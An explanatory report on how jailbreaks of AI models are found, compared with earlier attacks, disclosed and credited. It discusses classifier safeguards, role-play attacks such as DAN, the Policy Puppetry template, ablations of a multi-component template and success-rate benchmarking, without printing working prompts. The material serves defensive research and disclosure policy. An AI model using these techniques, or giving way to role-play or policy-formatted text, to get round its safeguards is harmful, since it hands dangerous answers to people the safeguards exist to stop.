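# How Jailbreaks of AI Models Are Disclosed and Credited

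## What universal jailbreaks and disclosure norms are

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get past its safeguards and obtain an answer it should have refused to give. Hobbyists, academics, government testers and staff at rival companies all write jailbreaks. Anyone who finds one has to decide whether to tell the company that makes the model, whether to tell anyone else, how much to publish, and how to get credit.

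People who look for flaws in ordinary software have argued over these questions for decades. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of software flaws to the companies that need to fix them. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) reduces the process to two questions: how to act on knowledge of a flaw, and whom else to inform. The finder keeps asking both until no further action or notice is needed. Most of the customs around jailbreaks come from software security, and they only partly fit language models.

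### How developers safeguard a model

A language model produces text by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. This procedure doesn't distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, so developers add layers of protection. One layer is refusal training, in which they train the model further until it declines requests they consider dangerous. The model's refusals then come from patterns it learned in training rather than from a list of forbidden questions.

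Classifiers, a separate layer of defense, are smaller AI systems that run beside the main model, check the user's request or the model's answer, and block the exchange if it looks harmful. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that its first system of this kind cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more computing and increased refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%. That system judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss answers that look harmless without the question. The successor, published in January 2026, judges the two together. In every conversation, a probe that needs little computing first checks the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and anything suspicious goes to a stronger classifier. The extra computing fell to about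 1%.

Developers also search past conversations for patterns of misuse. This monitoring happens too late to stop any single harmful answer, but it can show that someone is collecting such answers. Developers also limit who may use certain models. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the whole arrangement as "defense in depth", in which each layer is imperfect but an attacker has to get through several.

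"The model was jailbroken" can therefore mean quite different things. One prompt may get the model to answer, only for a classifier to block the answer. Another may get past the classifiers but be detected by monitoring a day later. Anthropic also deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign, a buffer it calls the safety margin. A prompt that gets past the classifiers but reaches only this buffer has beaten a safeguard, but it has obtained little or nothing of use to a criminal. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. Finders and developers are likely to disagree about whether a given finding belongs in that category, since the developer decides where the buffer lies.

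### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Writers often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, a habit the programmer Simon Willison criticised on his weblog in March 2024. Jailbreaking tries to subvert a model's own safety filters, according to the distinction quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Prompt injection attacks an application built on a model, and it works because the application joins its developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text from elsewhere.

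In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV, and the model follows it. The recruiter is the victim of this prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the one trying to get round the model's rules. An attack can combine the two, as IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* points out, since injected text may contain a jailbreak. But prompt injections and jailbreaks call for different reports to different people. The builder of the recruiting tool can do a good deal about prompt injection by limiting what the tool may do, while a jailbreak of the underlying model is mainly a matter for the model's developer.

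### Narrow, universal and transferable jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few requests. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. A transferable jailbreak works on models from several developers with little or no change. A jailbreak can be universal without being transferable, and vice versa.

Usage in the field is looser than this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, describes "universal flaws" that can affect many systems at once, a property this report calls transferability. A well-known 2023 paper has both words in its title: *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Willison (2026) brought it up again during the dispute over Fable 5.

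People who use "universal" to mean that a jailbreak works across a range of questions still set different thresholds. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts a jailbreak as universal if the same added text works across many requests, even in unrelated domains. For cybersecurity, Anthropic asks whether a prompt unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. Through the form on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, the company invites reports of universal jailbreaks only if they elicit information about biological threats. The test in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's newer classifiers, used eight target queries, and an attack counted only if it drew answers to all eight that matched the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

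A claim to have found a universal jailbreak means little unless the finder names the set of requests it covers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker said that robustness varies a lot between domains, and gave a figure of about five hours for jailbreaking one model on biological misuse, a narrow category. The speaker credited targeted investment by companies for the safeguards that had improved.

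With that caution, universal jailbreaks are not rare. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports finding one in every system it had tested, although the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. As of January 2026, Anthropic's testers had spent over 1,700 hours on the newer classifiers without finding any that met the eight-query standard. In February AISI published a stronger attack method, and in April, according to CNAS, it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

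### The two oldest families

In a role-play attack, the user asks the model to speak as a character free of its rules. The best known is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which dates from the first months of ChatGPT and in which users asked the model to speak as an AI without restrictions. It was universal by any of the definitions above because, according to CNAS, users could add it to almost any request, whether about hacking, weapons or prohibited sexual content. Anthropic researchers quoted by VentureBeat wrote that such universal jailbreaks effectively turn a model into a version "without any safeguards".

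A template attack is a fixed text with a slot for any request. Once someone has worked out the text, others only need to copy it. Templates are also convenient for research because a tester can put hundreds of requests into the slot and count the answers. But a developer who obtains the text knows what to train against. IBM describes the resulting arms race, in which users share working prompts online, developers update their safeguards, and users revise the prompts.

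The families overlap. DAN, for example, was a role-play attack written as a template. Many jailbreaks that people later announced as new need to be compared with DAN to see how much they differ.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

In software security, the finder of a flaw can take one of three main positions on disclosure. One is secrecy, which keeps all information about the flaw private. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* notes that vendors sometimes prefer secrecy and sometimes enforce it with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars the signer from revealing specified information.

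Under full disclosure, the opposite policy, the finder publishes everything at once, including a working demonstration, and gives the vendor less than a day's warning or none. According to the case Bassill sets out in *Vulnerability disclosure*, vendors will not repair a flaw unless forced to, and the people running the software cannot defend themselves against a danger they don't know about. The obvious objection is that attackers also read what is published.

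Coordinated disclosure lies between the two. The finder tells the developer first and publishes later, at an agreed time or after a fixed period. The published account usually leaves out the working demonstration. CERT/CC favours this approach because users deserve to know about flaws in the products they use, but a hasty announcement exposes them before a fix exists. A slow vendor could abuse the arrangement by never being ready, but CERT/CC advises that finders need not wait indefinitely for a company that is making no progress.

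In coordinated disclosure, an embargo is the period when a reported finding is kept from the public so that the developer can fix it. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* defines it as an informal agreement, and participants may publish what they like once it expires. An NDA is a contract and can bind a finder for much longer. A coordinator is a third party, such as CERT/CC, that passes a report to all the affected companies and helps settle the timing.

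A bug bounty pays outsiders for reports of flaws. Anthropic ran one on its first classifiers, which uncovered one universal jailbreak. A safe harbor is a promise not to punish or sue people who test a system in good faith. This protection matters to people testing for jailbreaks because they have to ask the model for things its terms of use likely forbid.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a software flaw in a public catalogue, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. In 2021 the Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* asked what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers too. For jailbreaks, it is hard to decide whether the number should identify a particular wording, a technique, or the weakness in the model that both exploit.

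### Where jailbreaks differ from software bugs

That difficulty comes from the most basic difference, which is that a jailbreak exploits no faulty line of code. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a web form and the database behind it runs the command. Programmers can eliminate that flaw by using queries that keep instructions and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because everything in its prompt is text from which it predicts the next token. A similar argument applies to jailbreaks. Refusal depends on a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests that the model has learned from examples, and as CNAS observes, no model generalises perfectly from its examples. Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible for any developer.

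Whether a jailbreak works is also a matter of probability. The same jailbreak may fail four times and succeed on the fifth, whereas a software exploit usually either works on a given version or doesn't. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by an expert group under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be roughly 7%. The same jailbreak could then be described as working half the time or one time in fifteen, so a finder needs to state the number of tries. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a jailbreak obtains a full harmful answer. This rate also depends on who or what judges the answers.

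Fixes are partial for the same reason. After researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. This is a good result for a jailbreak, although a software patch that occasionally let the original exploit through would hardly count as a patch. If an embargo lasts until the flaw is fixed, somebody has to decide what percentage counts as fixed, and whether the figure should cover only the reported wording or its variants too.

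Models also change without notice. Someone who finds a software flaw can name the version affected, and a sceptic can often install that version and check. When a developer runs a model on its own computers, the safeguards may change from week to week under the same product name, and Anthropic says its classifiers might change over time. If a reported jailbreak doesn't work, an outsider will struggle to tell whether it has been fixed or never worked as described. Longpre and colleagues found that developers want every report to include the model, version, access route and location, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. However, a company that hosts its own model can protect every user at once, whereas traditional software vendors must wait for customers to install the update.

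A jailbreak technique may also work on the models of many competing developers, whereas a software flaw normally has an owner, the vendor whose product contains it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their rivals, so the finder has to notify each developer separately. CERT/CC faced an extreme form of this problem with a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. The method's inventors had not deployed any of these classifiers, and nobody had a list of the organizations that had.

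Open-weight models are harder still, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer can release a safer version, but the old copies keep working, so an embargo protects only those who later switch. The *International AI Safety Report* puts these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, the report's 2026 edition finds their misuse harder to prevent and trace.

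The older norms are still useful, because the reasons for warning a developer before the public also apply to jailbreaks, at least where the developer can act on the warning. But the differences undermine the assumption that a report concerns one defect in one product, and that the defect will be gone after a certain date. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee therefore propose a separate process for machine learning, modelled on the one for software but not limited to security vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues also prefer the word "flaw", which they define to cover any condition that allows someone to violate a system's explicit or implicit policy. This definition suits jailbreaks well, but it also gives the developer, who writes the policy, a large say in what counts as a flaw.

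### The path of a finding

In an orderly case, the finder first compares the jailbreak with prior art, the earlier public work used to check whether it is new. A jailbreak that combines known techniques may be new only in part. The comparison also bears on priority, meaning who found or published something first. The jailbreak is then graded, though the industry had no common standard for this when Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4 in July 2026. The finder reports the jailbreak to the developer, a coordinator, or both, and an embargo gives them time to respond. The jailbreak is then published, either in full or without the working details. As credit, the finder may receive a named acknowledgement, a payment, or neither.

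Longpre and colleagues observe that many finders post their jailbreaks directly to social media, sometimes irresponsibly. They partly blame reporting channels that even experienced researchers have trouble finding. A public post gives the finder a dated record, which helps show who found the jailbreak first, but the developer then learns of it no sooner than the people who might misuse it.

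## How a new jailbreak is compared with earlier attacks

Finders usually announce a jailbreak as new. "New" can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one often has no bearing on the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| New mechanism: the jailbreak exploits a weakness that no earlier attack used | It works without any known component, and fails once the new ingredient is gone |
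| New combination: nobody had put these known components together before | A search of prior art for the same mix, and tests of the whole against its parts |
| New wording: an old template in a fresh text | A comparison with the texts already in circulation |
| New reach: one jailbreak works on more models than earlier ones did | The same text run on every model, beside older attacks |
| Renewed success: it works on models that developers have since hardened against its kind | Older attacks of that kind failing on the same models, under the same judge |

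The claim to have found a new mechanism is the largest of these and the hardest to prove, because researchers know little about why the old attacks work. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) call the mechanisms "poorly understood" in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* A finder who says an attack works because the model mistakes the prompt for something else is usually offering a hypothesis. New wording matters a good deal to a developer whose filter recognises only the old text, even if it sounds trivial by comparison.

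### Policy Puppetry

On 24 April 2025, four researchers at HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI systems, announced a template attack called Policy Puppetry. *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt written to resemble a policy file, which is structured text that tells a program what it may do. For the universal version, the researchers added role-play, which they called well known, and some encoding of the request.

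HiddenLayer described its technique as the "first, post-instruction hierarchy, universal, and transferable" way to bypass the safeguards of all major models. Instruction hierarchy training teaches a model to prioritize its operator's standing instructions over anything a user types.

The claim that the attack works on many models is the best supported. McCauley and colleagues listed 21 models from eight providers and marked the attack as effective on all of them. It needed "minor adjustments" for three, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none for the other 18, so it is transferable by any ordinary definition. But the table gives only a "yes" for each model, without the success rate, the number of requests or attempts, or who or what judged the answers. A "yes" could therefore mean that the attack worked 19 times out of 20 or only once.

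Whether the attack was the "first" depends on the words about the instruction hierarchy. Without them the claim is false, since the 2023 paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* had already claimed an attack that was both universal and transferable. The qualified claim is that such an attack works again, but HiddenLayer published no runs of older attacks on the same models to show that they had stopped working. Older attacks still worked on at least one of those models, GPT-4o. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them again, and two from October 2024, FlipAttack and AIR, succeeded on 98% and 100% of requests to GPT-4o. Beating GPT-4o in April 2025 therefore doesn't show that HiddenLayer's attack was new. It may still have been the first single text to work on so many models of that generation.

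HiddenLayer also argued that the attack works because models learn from a great deal of policy-like text and so treat a prompt that looks like policy as an instruction. This is plausible, but the announcement contains no test of it. Attacks that wrap a request in a structured format had also already been published. Fang and colleagues class AIR as one, along with QueryAttack from February 2025. The policy format could be a new mechanism or a new wording of that older idea, depending on how narrowly the category is defined. HiddenLayer's own description, "a novel combination" of an in-house technique and role-play, is the most modest version of the claim and the easiest to accept.

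The trade press did not resolve these claims. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* mentioned some earlier jailbreak methods but quoted nobody outside HiddenLayer about Policy Puppetry. The criticism came from programmers on the forum Hacker News, in the thread *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*. One user called the attack a variant of the classic request that a model pretend to be somebody else. Another called the announcement an "advertorial" for HiddenLayer's detection product, which the announcement does promote.

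Several users tried the attack. One failed with DeepSeek's models and concluded that either the researchers were lying or DeepSeek had already patched it. Another succeeded with DeepSeek V3, but used the variant meant to reveal a model's hidden instructions. A third reported that the search service Perplexity answered the question without any jailbreak. These anonymous, one-off attempts can't refute anything, but the Perplexity report is relevant because HiddenLayer had published no results for the same requests asked plainly.

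The closest thing to a reply came in a HiddenLayer webinar on 8 May 2025. According to an attendee's notes, published as *Policy Puppetry* (2025), the speakers called it a misconception that the attack needs role-play or encoding. They said role-play had only sped up the discovery of the universal version, and that most real applications can be hijacked without it.

That answers the criticism that Policy Puppetry is just role-play, but mainly for a different task, making a company's chatbot ignore its operator's rules. The speakers acknowledged that encoding had helped the universal jailbreak that made headlines transfer between models. Old components therefore contributed to its success, and success rates with and without them would have shown how much.

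### A template whose parts were all known

Rich Barton-Cooper ran a test of that kind on a jailbreak found by accident. In September 2025 Barton-Cooper was at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, building monitors to catch AI agents that misbehave covertly. To get training examples for the monitors, Barton-Cooper had written a prompt that made models produce fictitious records of such misbehaviour. Barton-Cooper turned this prompt into a template that drew harmful answers from one model in two or three hours, and about three days later had confirmed that the template worked on three of the four leading models tried, without tuning it for any of them.

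The full evaluation, published in 2026 without the template, tested 23 models from seven developers with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the answers using StrongREJECT, a published guide for rating how specific and convincing an answer is. Only a perfect score counted as a success. The attack success rate on the nine most vulnerable models was between 84% and 100%.

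Barton-Cooper also sent every request to the models without the jailbreak template, a comparison missing from HiddenLayer's announcement. The jailbreak did worse than plain requests on Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 15 of the plain requests, mostly with a remark that the information was public, and none of those inside the template.

Newer models were generally harder to jailbreak. With reasoning switched off, the success rate was 96% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56% on Gemini 3 Pro and 34% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, cut the rate on Kimi K2.5 from 99% to 24% but raised it slightly on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A claim that a jailbreak "works on" a model is hard to interpret without the settings used, because the same model can give very different results with reasoning on or off.

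A search of the literature after the discovery convinced Barton-Cooper that every component was already documented. The families were appeals to authority, fictional framing, personas and structured formats. For the last of these Barton-Cooper cited Policy Puppetry, so an attack announced as novel in 2025 was serving as prior art a little over a year later. Barton-Cooper claimed no new technique, only an evaluation of the combination. (The jailbreaker known as Pliny published a prompt with a similar framing, which raises a separate question of priority.)

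The ablation removed one of six components at a time, keeping the rest of the template as close to the original as possible. Removing the most important one cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, to almost zero. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same change cut it by 49 points, to 47% of requests. Removing another component made no difference on any model, which surprised Barton-Cooper. Each of the other five affected the success rate on at least one model, but which ones had an effect varied from model to model.

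So the component responsible for a jailbreak's success can differ between models, and even on one model there may not be a single such component. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a second component was also vital. When a template needs both of two parts, it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the success, which is a problem for anyone using ablation to divide credit for a combined jailbreak.

The ablation removed one component at a time, so it cannot show whether the component that made no difference was useless or whether another component was doing the same job. Each removal also shortened the prompt, a confound that Barton-Cooper acknowledged. The ablation is good evidence that most of the components contributed, but weaker evidence that each would have failed without the others, because it did not test any component alone. Barton-Cooper withheld which component was which for safety reasons,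 so readers cannot check the ranking against earlier work.

### Building jailbreaks from known components

Barton-Cooper broke a working jailbreak into its components, while FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, started from separate components. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 components, mostly from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, with a few of their own. They adapted the techniques instead of copying the texts, because they expected developers to have already blocked widely circulated prompts.

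The components allow more than a hundred million valid combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced tester specified another 500 by hand. They had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running everything against everything would have cost too much, so they screened in three stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 fresh ones. The survivors faced all 72, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal for that model and domain. In July 2026 the four flagship models gave these results:

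| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

How much a new jailbreak adds depends on how easily existing parts already break the same model. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, so another combination that breaks Grok 4.5 adds very little, even if it is original. A working combination for Claude Fable 5 would add more.

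Whether a jailbreak counts as universal also depends on the threshold. Barton-Cooper's template obtained full answers to only 34% of all requests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but to 26 of the 29 cyber requests (90%). It would count as universal under a rule that requires 75% in any one domain, although the two studies used different requests and different judges.

FAR.AI's method averages each component's effect over many combinations, which avoids a weakness of testing components in a single template, as the ablation did. Each optional component in the random pool was included independently of the others, so Timm and colleagues could compare the success rate of all combinations that included a component with the rate of all those that did not. The five components that the expert favoured most, relative to the random search, all raised the success rate, while five that the expert left out had no effect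 or lowered it. As in Barton-Cooper's ablation, some components helped on every vulnerable model and others only on particular models or topics.

The expert's combinations were much stronger than the random ones, but both tended to succeed against the same models in the same domains. Across the ten pairs of vulnerable model and domain, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise strengthened attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed, so by their account the expert's combinations were not a new kind of attack.

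FAR.AI's summary for a general audience, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that every weakness found belongs to a known class of attack. This is true, but the testers built nearly all their attacks from known classes, so the result was almost guaranteed and cannot show that no unknown classes exist. The zero counts need similar caution, because the audit left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be especially effective against the strongest models. The audit also found nothing on the older GPT-5.5, for which AISI had found a universal jailbreak in April. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak in the meantime, or a fixed list of components may miss what a determined team can find.

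The audit's counts are probably too low, if anything. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses and compared their labels with the automated judge's. The judge wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

### Comparing texts and sorting techniques

Someone who finds a jailbreak can start checking whether it is new by comparing its text with known prompts. Xinyue Shen and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *"Do Anything Now"*, first posted in 2023. For a later version of the paper, they gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They measured how many small edits it would take to turn each prompt into each of the others, linked those that were close, and used an algorithm that found 131 clusters in the resulting network. The method suited a period when people copied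 the DAN prompt and changed a few lines.

Text comparison misses paraphrases and translations that use the same technique as the original but share almost none of its text. It can also wrongly match two prompts that share long stretches of padding but differ in the part that makes the attack work. HiddenLayer's speakers said in the webinar that similarity-based tools catch the Policy Puppetry examples from the company's announcement, but that the format is loose enough for an attacker to rephrase it. Text comparison also requires the prompt's text, which careful finders increasingly withhold.

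A taxonomy sorts attacks by what they do rather than by wording. Fang and colleagues use two scales. The first describes how an attack arrives at its prompt: in a single pass, by sampling many candidates, by adjusting to its own records, or by learning from the target's replies. The second describes how it packages the request: through rephrasing, stories and roles, structured formats, disguise, or a mixture of strategies. Of their 30 attacks, 22 fall into two of the five packaging classes, stories and disguise, so by this measure most of the recent literature consists of variations on two ideas.

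Attacks in a class as large as disguise can differ widely in effectiveness. AIM succeeded on 0% of requests to GPT-5.1, while JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded on 94%, so a developer told that a new jailbreak "is only disguise" would not know how well to expect it to work. FAR.AI uses yet another classification, sorting its components by whether they carry the harmful request, support it, transform it or follow it up. Whether an attack belongs to a known family therefore depends partly on which classification one uses.

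In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to derive the categories from the attacks themselves. They extracted a dictionary of basic "skills" from earlier jailbreaks and tested whether it could explain attacks that were not used to build it. They report that a small number of earlier skills explained each unseen attack, and that the explanations improved as the dictionary grew. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, since a larger dictionary can describe more of anything. Their training result is stronger evidence that new attacks reuse earlier skills. Models trained on varied combinations of the skills resisted unseen attacks substantially better, which would be odd if those attacks relied on something wholly new. Still, a dictionary drawn from past attacks is least reliable for the case of interest, a jailbreak with a new mechanism, because it may describe the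 familiar parts and leave out the rest.

### Running the old attacks again

To show that a new jailbreak works better than an old one, somebody has to run both on the same models, with the same requests and the same judge. Comparing their texts or categories is not enough. Fang and colleagues automated much of this testing work in 2026. Their system of AI agents reads a jailbreak paper, writes the attack as code and checks the code against the paper, in 28 minutes on average. Across 30 attacks, the rebuilt versions came within 5.7 percentage points of the published success rates on average, though individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 above.

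They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Six attacks had no success at all on GPT-5.1, including DeepInception, an early fictional framing attack, and TAP, a 2023 attack with a published success rate of 94% on GPT-4o. Others from late 2025 reached 90% or more. A new attack that works on half of all requests to GPT-5.1 could therefore be presented as a breakthrough compared with DeepInception or a disappointment compared with JAIL-CON-CIT. Because the choice of baseline strongly affects how good a new attack looks, a fair comparison needs the strongest recent attacks as well as the famous ones.

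An old attack that fails alone may still be harmful in combination with others. DeepInception, which uses fictional framing, fails on GPT-5.1, but fictional framing is also one of the families in Barton-Cooper's template. Rerunning whole attacks cannot show whether an old technique still contributes to a combined attack. That requires an ablation or a design like FAR.AI's.

The rebuilt attack may also be a poor copy. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built from the paper alone with versions that also used the original code. With the code, the average success rate rose from 66.5% to 86.3%, and one attack gained almost 49 percentage points. A finder may therefore beat a rival's method only because they rebuilt it from a vague description. *Paper2Skill* (2026), which also deals with converting papers into tests, separates whether a converted attack succeeds from whether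 it preserves the published method. Withholding an attack's code for safety makes the attack a less faithful baseline for the next one.

An attack's measured success can depend more on how the answers are scored than on the attack itself. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. Translating requests into languages with little training data ranked first, with 96.0% success, under a simple check for refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, when a language model scored the answers using the StrongREJECT guide. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

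Using one judge for every attack doesn't fully solve this. DeepInception scored zero on all three models under a classifier trained on human preferences, but 37.3% under the StrongREJECT judge. The classifier may mishandle answers written as fiction, and if so, it would consistently underrate attacks that use fiction. Researchers can at least choose a judge whose verdicts tend to match people's. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports 69% to 90% agreement with human labels for four judges, depending on the judge and the data. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges on two human-labelled datasets and found JADES the most accurate overall, with StrongREJECT and HarmBench also strong.

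A fair comparison also gives both attacks the same number of tries, since repetition alone raises the success rate. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent tries. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons, an attack that rewrites the request led DeepInception by 32 points. When they allowed both attacks at most five responses, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also changed how the rewriting attack searches, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

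The simplest baseline is no attack at all. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old model, 100 times each in their original wording. Even under the StrongREJECT judge, half of the requests got at least one answer that counted as harmful. A jailbreak allowed 100 tries per request on that model therefore has to succeed on more than 50% of the requests to show any improvement. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by measuring how far an attack lowers a model's safety score from its score without an attack. It also notes that existing benchmarks each define their own categories of harm, so results for a category in one benchmark do not carry over to another. A finder therefore cannot reliably compare a new attack with an earlier one using scores from different benchmarks.

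### Whether coined names help

A common complaint is that researchers and companies give old attacks new names to make them look like discoveries. The evidence on reuse supports this to a fair extent. According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, many "new" prompts reuse the same tactics, and most of the 30 separately named attacks in Fang and colleagues' collection package their requests in one of two ways. A company that sells a detection product also has a commercial reason to give an attack a memorable name rather than a plain description such as "structured format with role-play".

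The argument for naming a technique is that defenders need a way to refer to it as its wording changes. HiddenLayer's speakers urged defenders to detect the concept behind Policy Puppetry rather than particular strings, and a shared name makes it easier to collect the variants that such a detector must catch. Fang and colleagues' results show that a label like "disguise" is too broad, because it covers attacks that range from useless to nearly certain to succeed. In Barton-Cooper's search for prior art, the published name also offered a way to identify one component as already known.

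On balance, naming jailbreaks seems useful, provided that each name refers to a technique others could recognise and the announcement lists the older components used with it. Policy Puppetry meets both conditions reasonably well, because HiddenLayer gave the name to its in-house technique and said it had added role-play. However, HiddenLayer's use of the word "first" needed a comparison with older attacks, which the company did not publish.

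## Who counts as the first finder

Several people can find the same jailbreak independently, because a search of prior art will not turn up findings that were kept private. Who came first then depends on which event counts: finding the jailbreak, reporting it, posting it, or publishing a paper about it.

### Four rules for priority

Suppose Ana finds a jailbreak in March and tells nobody. Ben independently finds the same one in April and reports it to the developer under an NDA. Chen posts it online in May, and Dana publishes a paper on it in June. Ana made the first private discovery, Ben the first valid report, Chen the first public post and Dana the first academic publication, but the public will probably believe that Chen found it.

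A bug bounty programme rewards the first person whose report its staff can confirm, and closes later reports of the same flaw as duplicates. The company dates every report, so the order is rarely in doubt, but it also decides which reports are valid and which describe the same flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a study of duplicate reports in ordinary software, describes a Chrome flaw with two supposed duplicates. One turned out to concern a different program, and nobody could reproduce the other. Jailbreaks make both decisions harder. A jailbreak that works one time in five may fail when the developer tries it, and its finder could lose priority to someone whose later report happened to work on the first attempt. Two prompts may also use the same technique in different words.

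The company may also have found the flaw itself. Two outsiders reported another Chrome flaw on 21 and 28 March 2012, and on 4 April a member of Google's security team wrote that Google had also found it internally. A finder usually has to take the company's word for this.

Credit records often omit the second finder. In 2014 the Finnish company Codenomicon and Neel Mehta of Google independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other. OpenSSL's list of vulnerabilities credits only Mehta.

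In academia, credit for a finding normally goes to whoever publishes it first, and a dated preprint is usually enough. This favours people who write papers. Barton-Cooper's write-up, for example, cites Shen and colleagues for the DAN family, although Shen's group had collected prompts that hobbyists were already sharing.

Online communities credit the first public post, which anyone can check. This rule rewards speed. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) reports that two security companies separately announced attacks on GPT-5 a day after OpenAI unveiled it. The United Nations University's summary *AI Social Engineering* accordingly gives one day as the "time to first jailbreak". That is the time to the first announcement, since somebody may have jailbroken the model earlier without announcing it.

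### Barton-Cooper and Pliny

Barton-Cooper reports discovering the template described in the previous section on 9 September 2025. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, later published a prompt with a similar fictional framing that worked on GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which introduced that model, is dated 11 December, so unless Pliny had early access, the post came about three months or more after Barton-Cooper's discovery. Barton-Cooper says the two worked independently and that the private finding slightly predates Pliny's post.

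This compares a private date with a public one. Pliny's post shows only the latest date by which Pliny had the prompt, and Pliny may have written it long before. On the known dates, Barton-Cooper made the first private discovery and also the first report, because Barton-Cooper began contacting developers in September. Pliny made the first public post. An academic might credit neither of them with the framing, because the DeepInception paper described a very similar one in 2023. Barton-Cooper and Pliny also converged on one component but not on the same text, so it is debatable whether they found "the same jailbreak".

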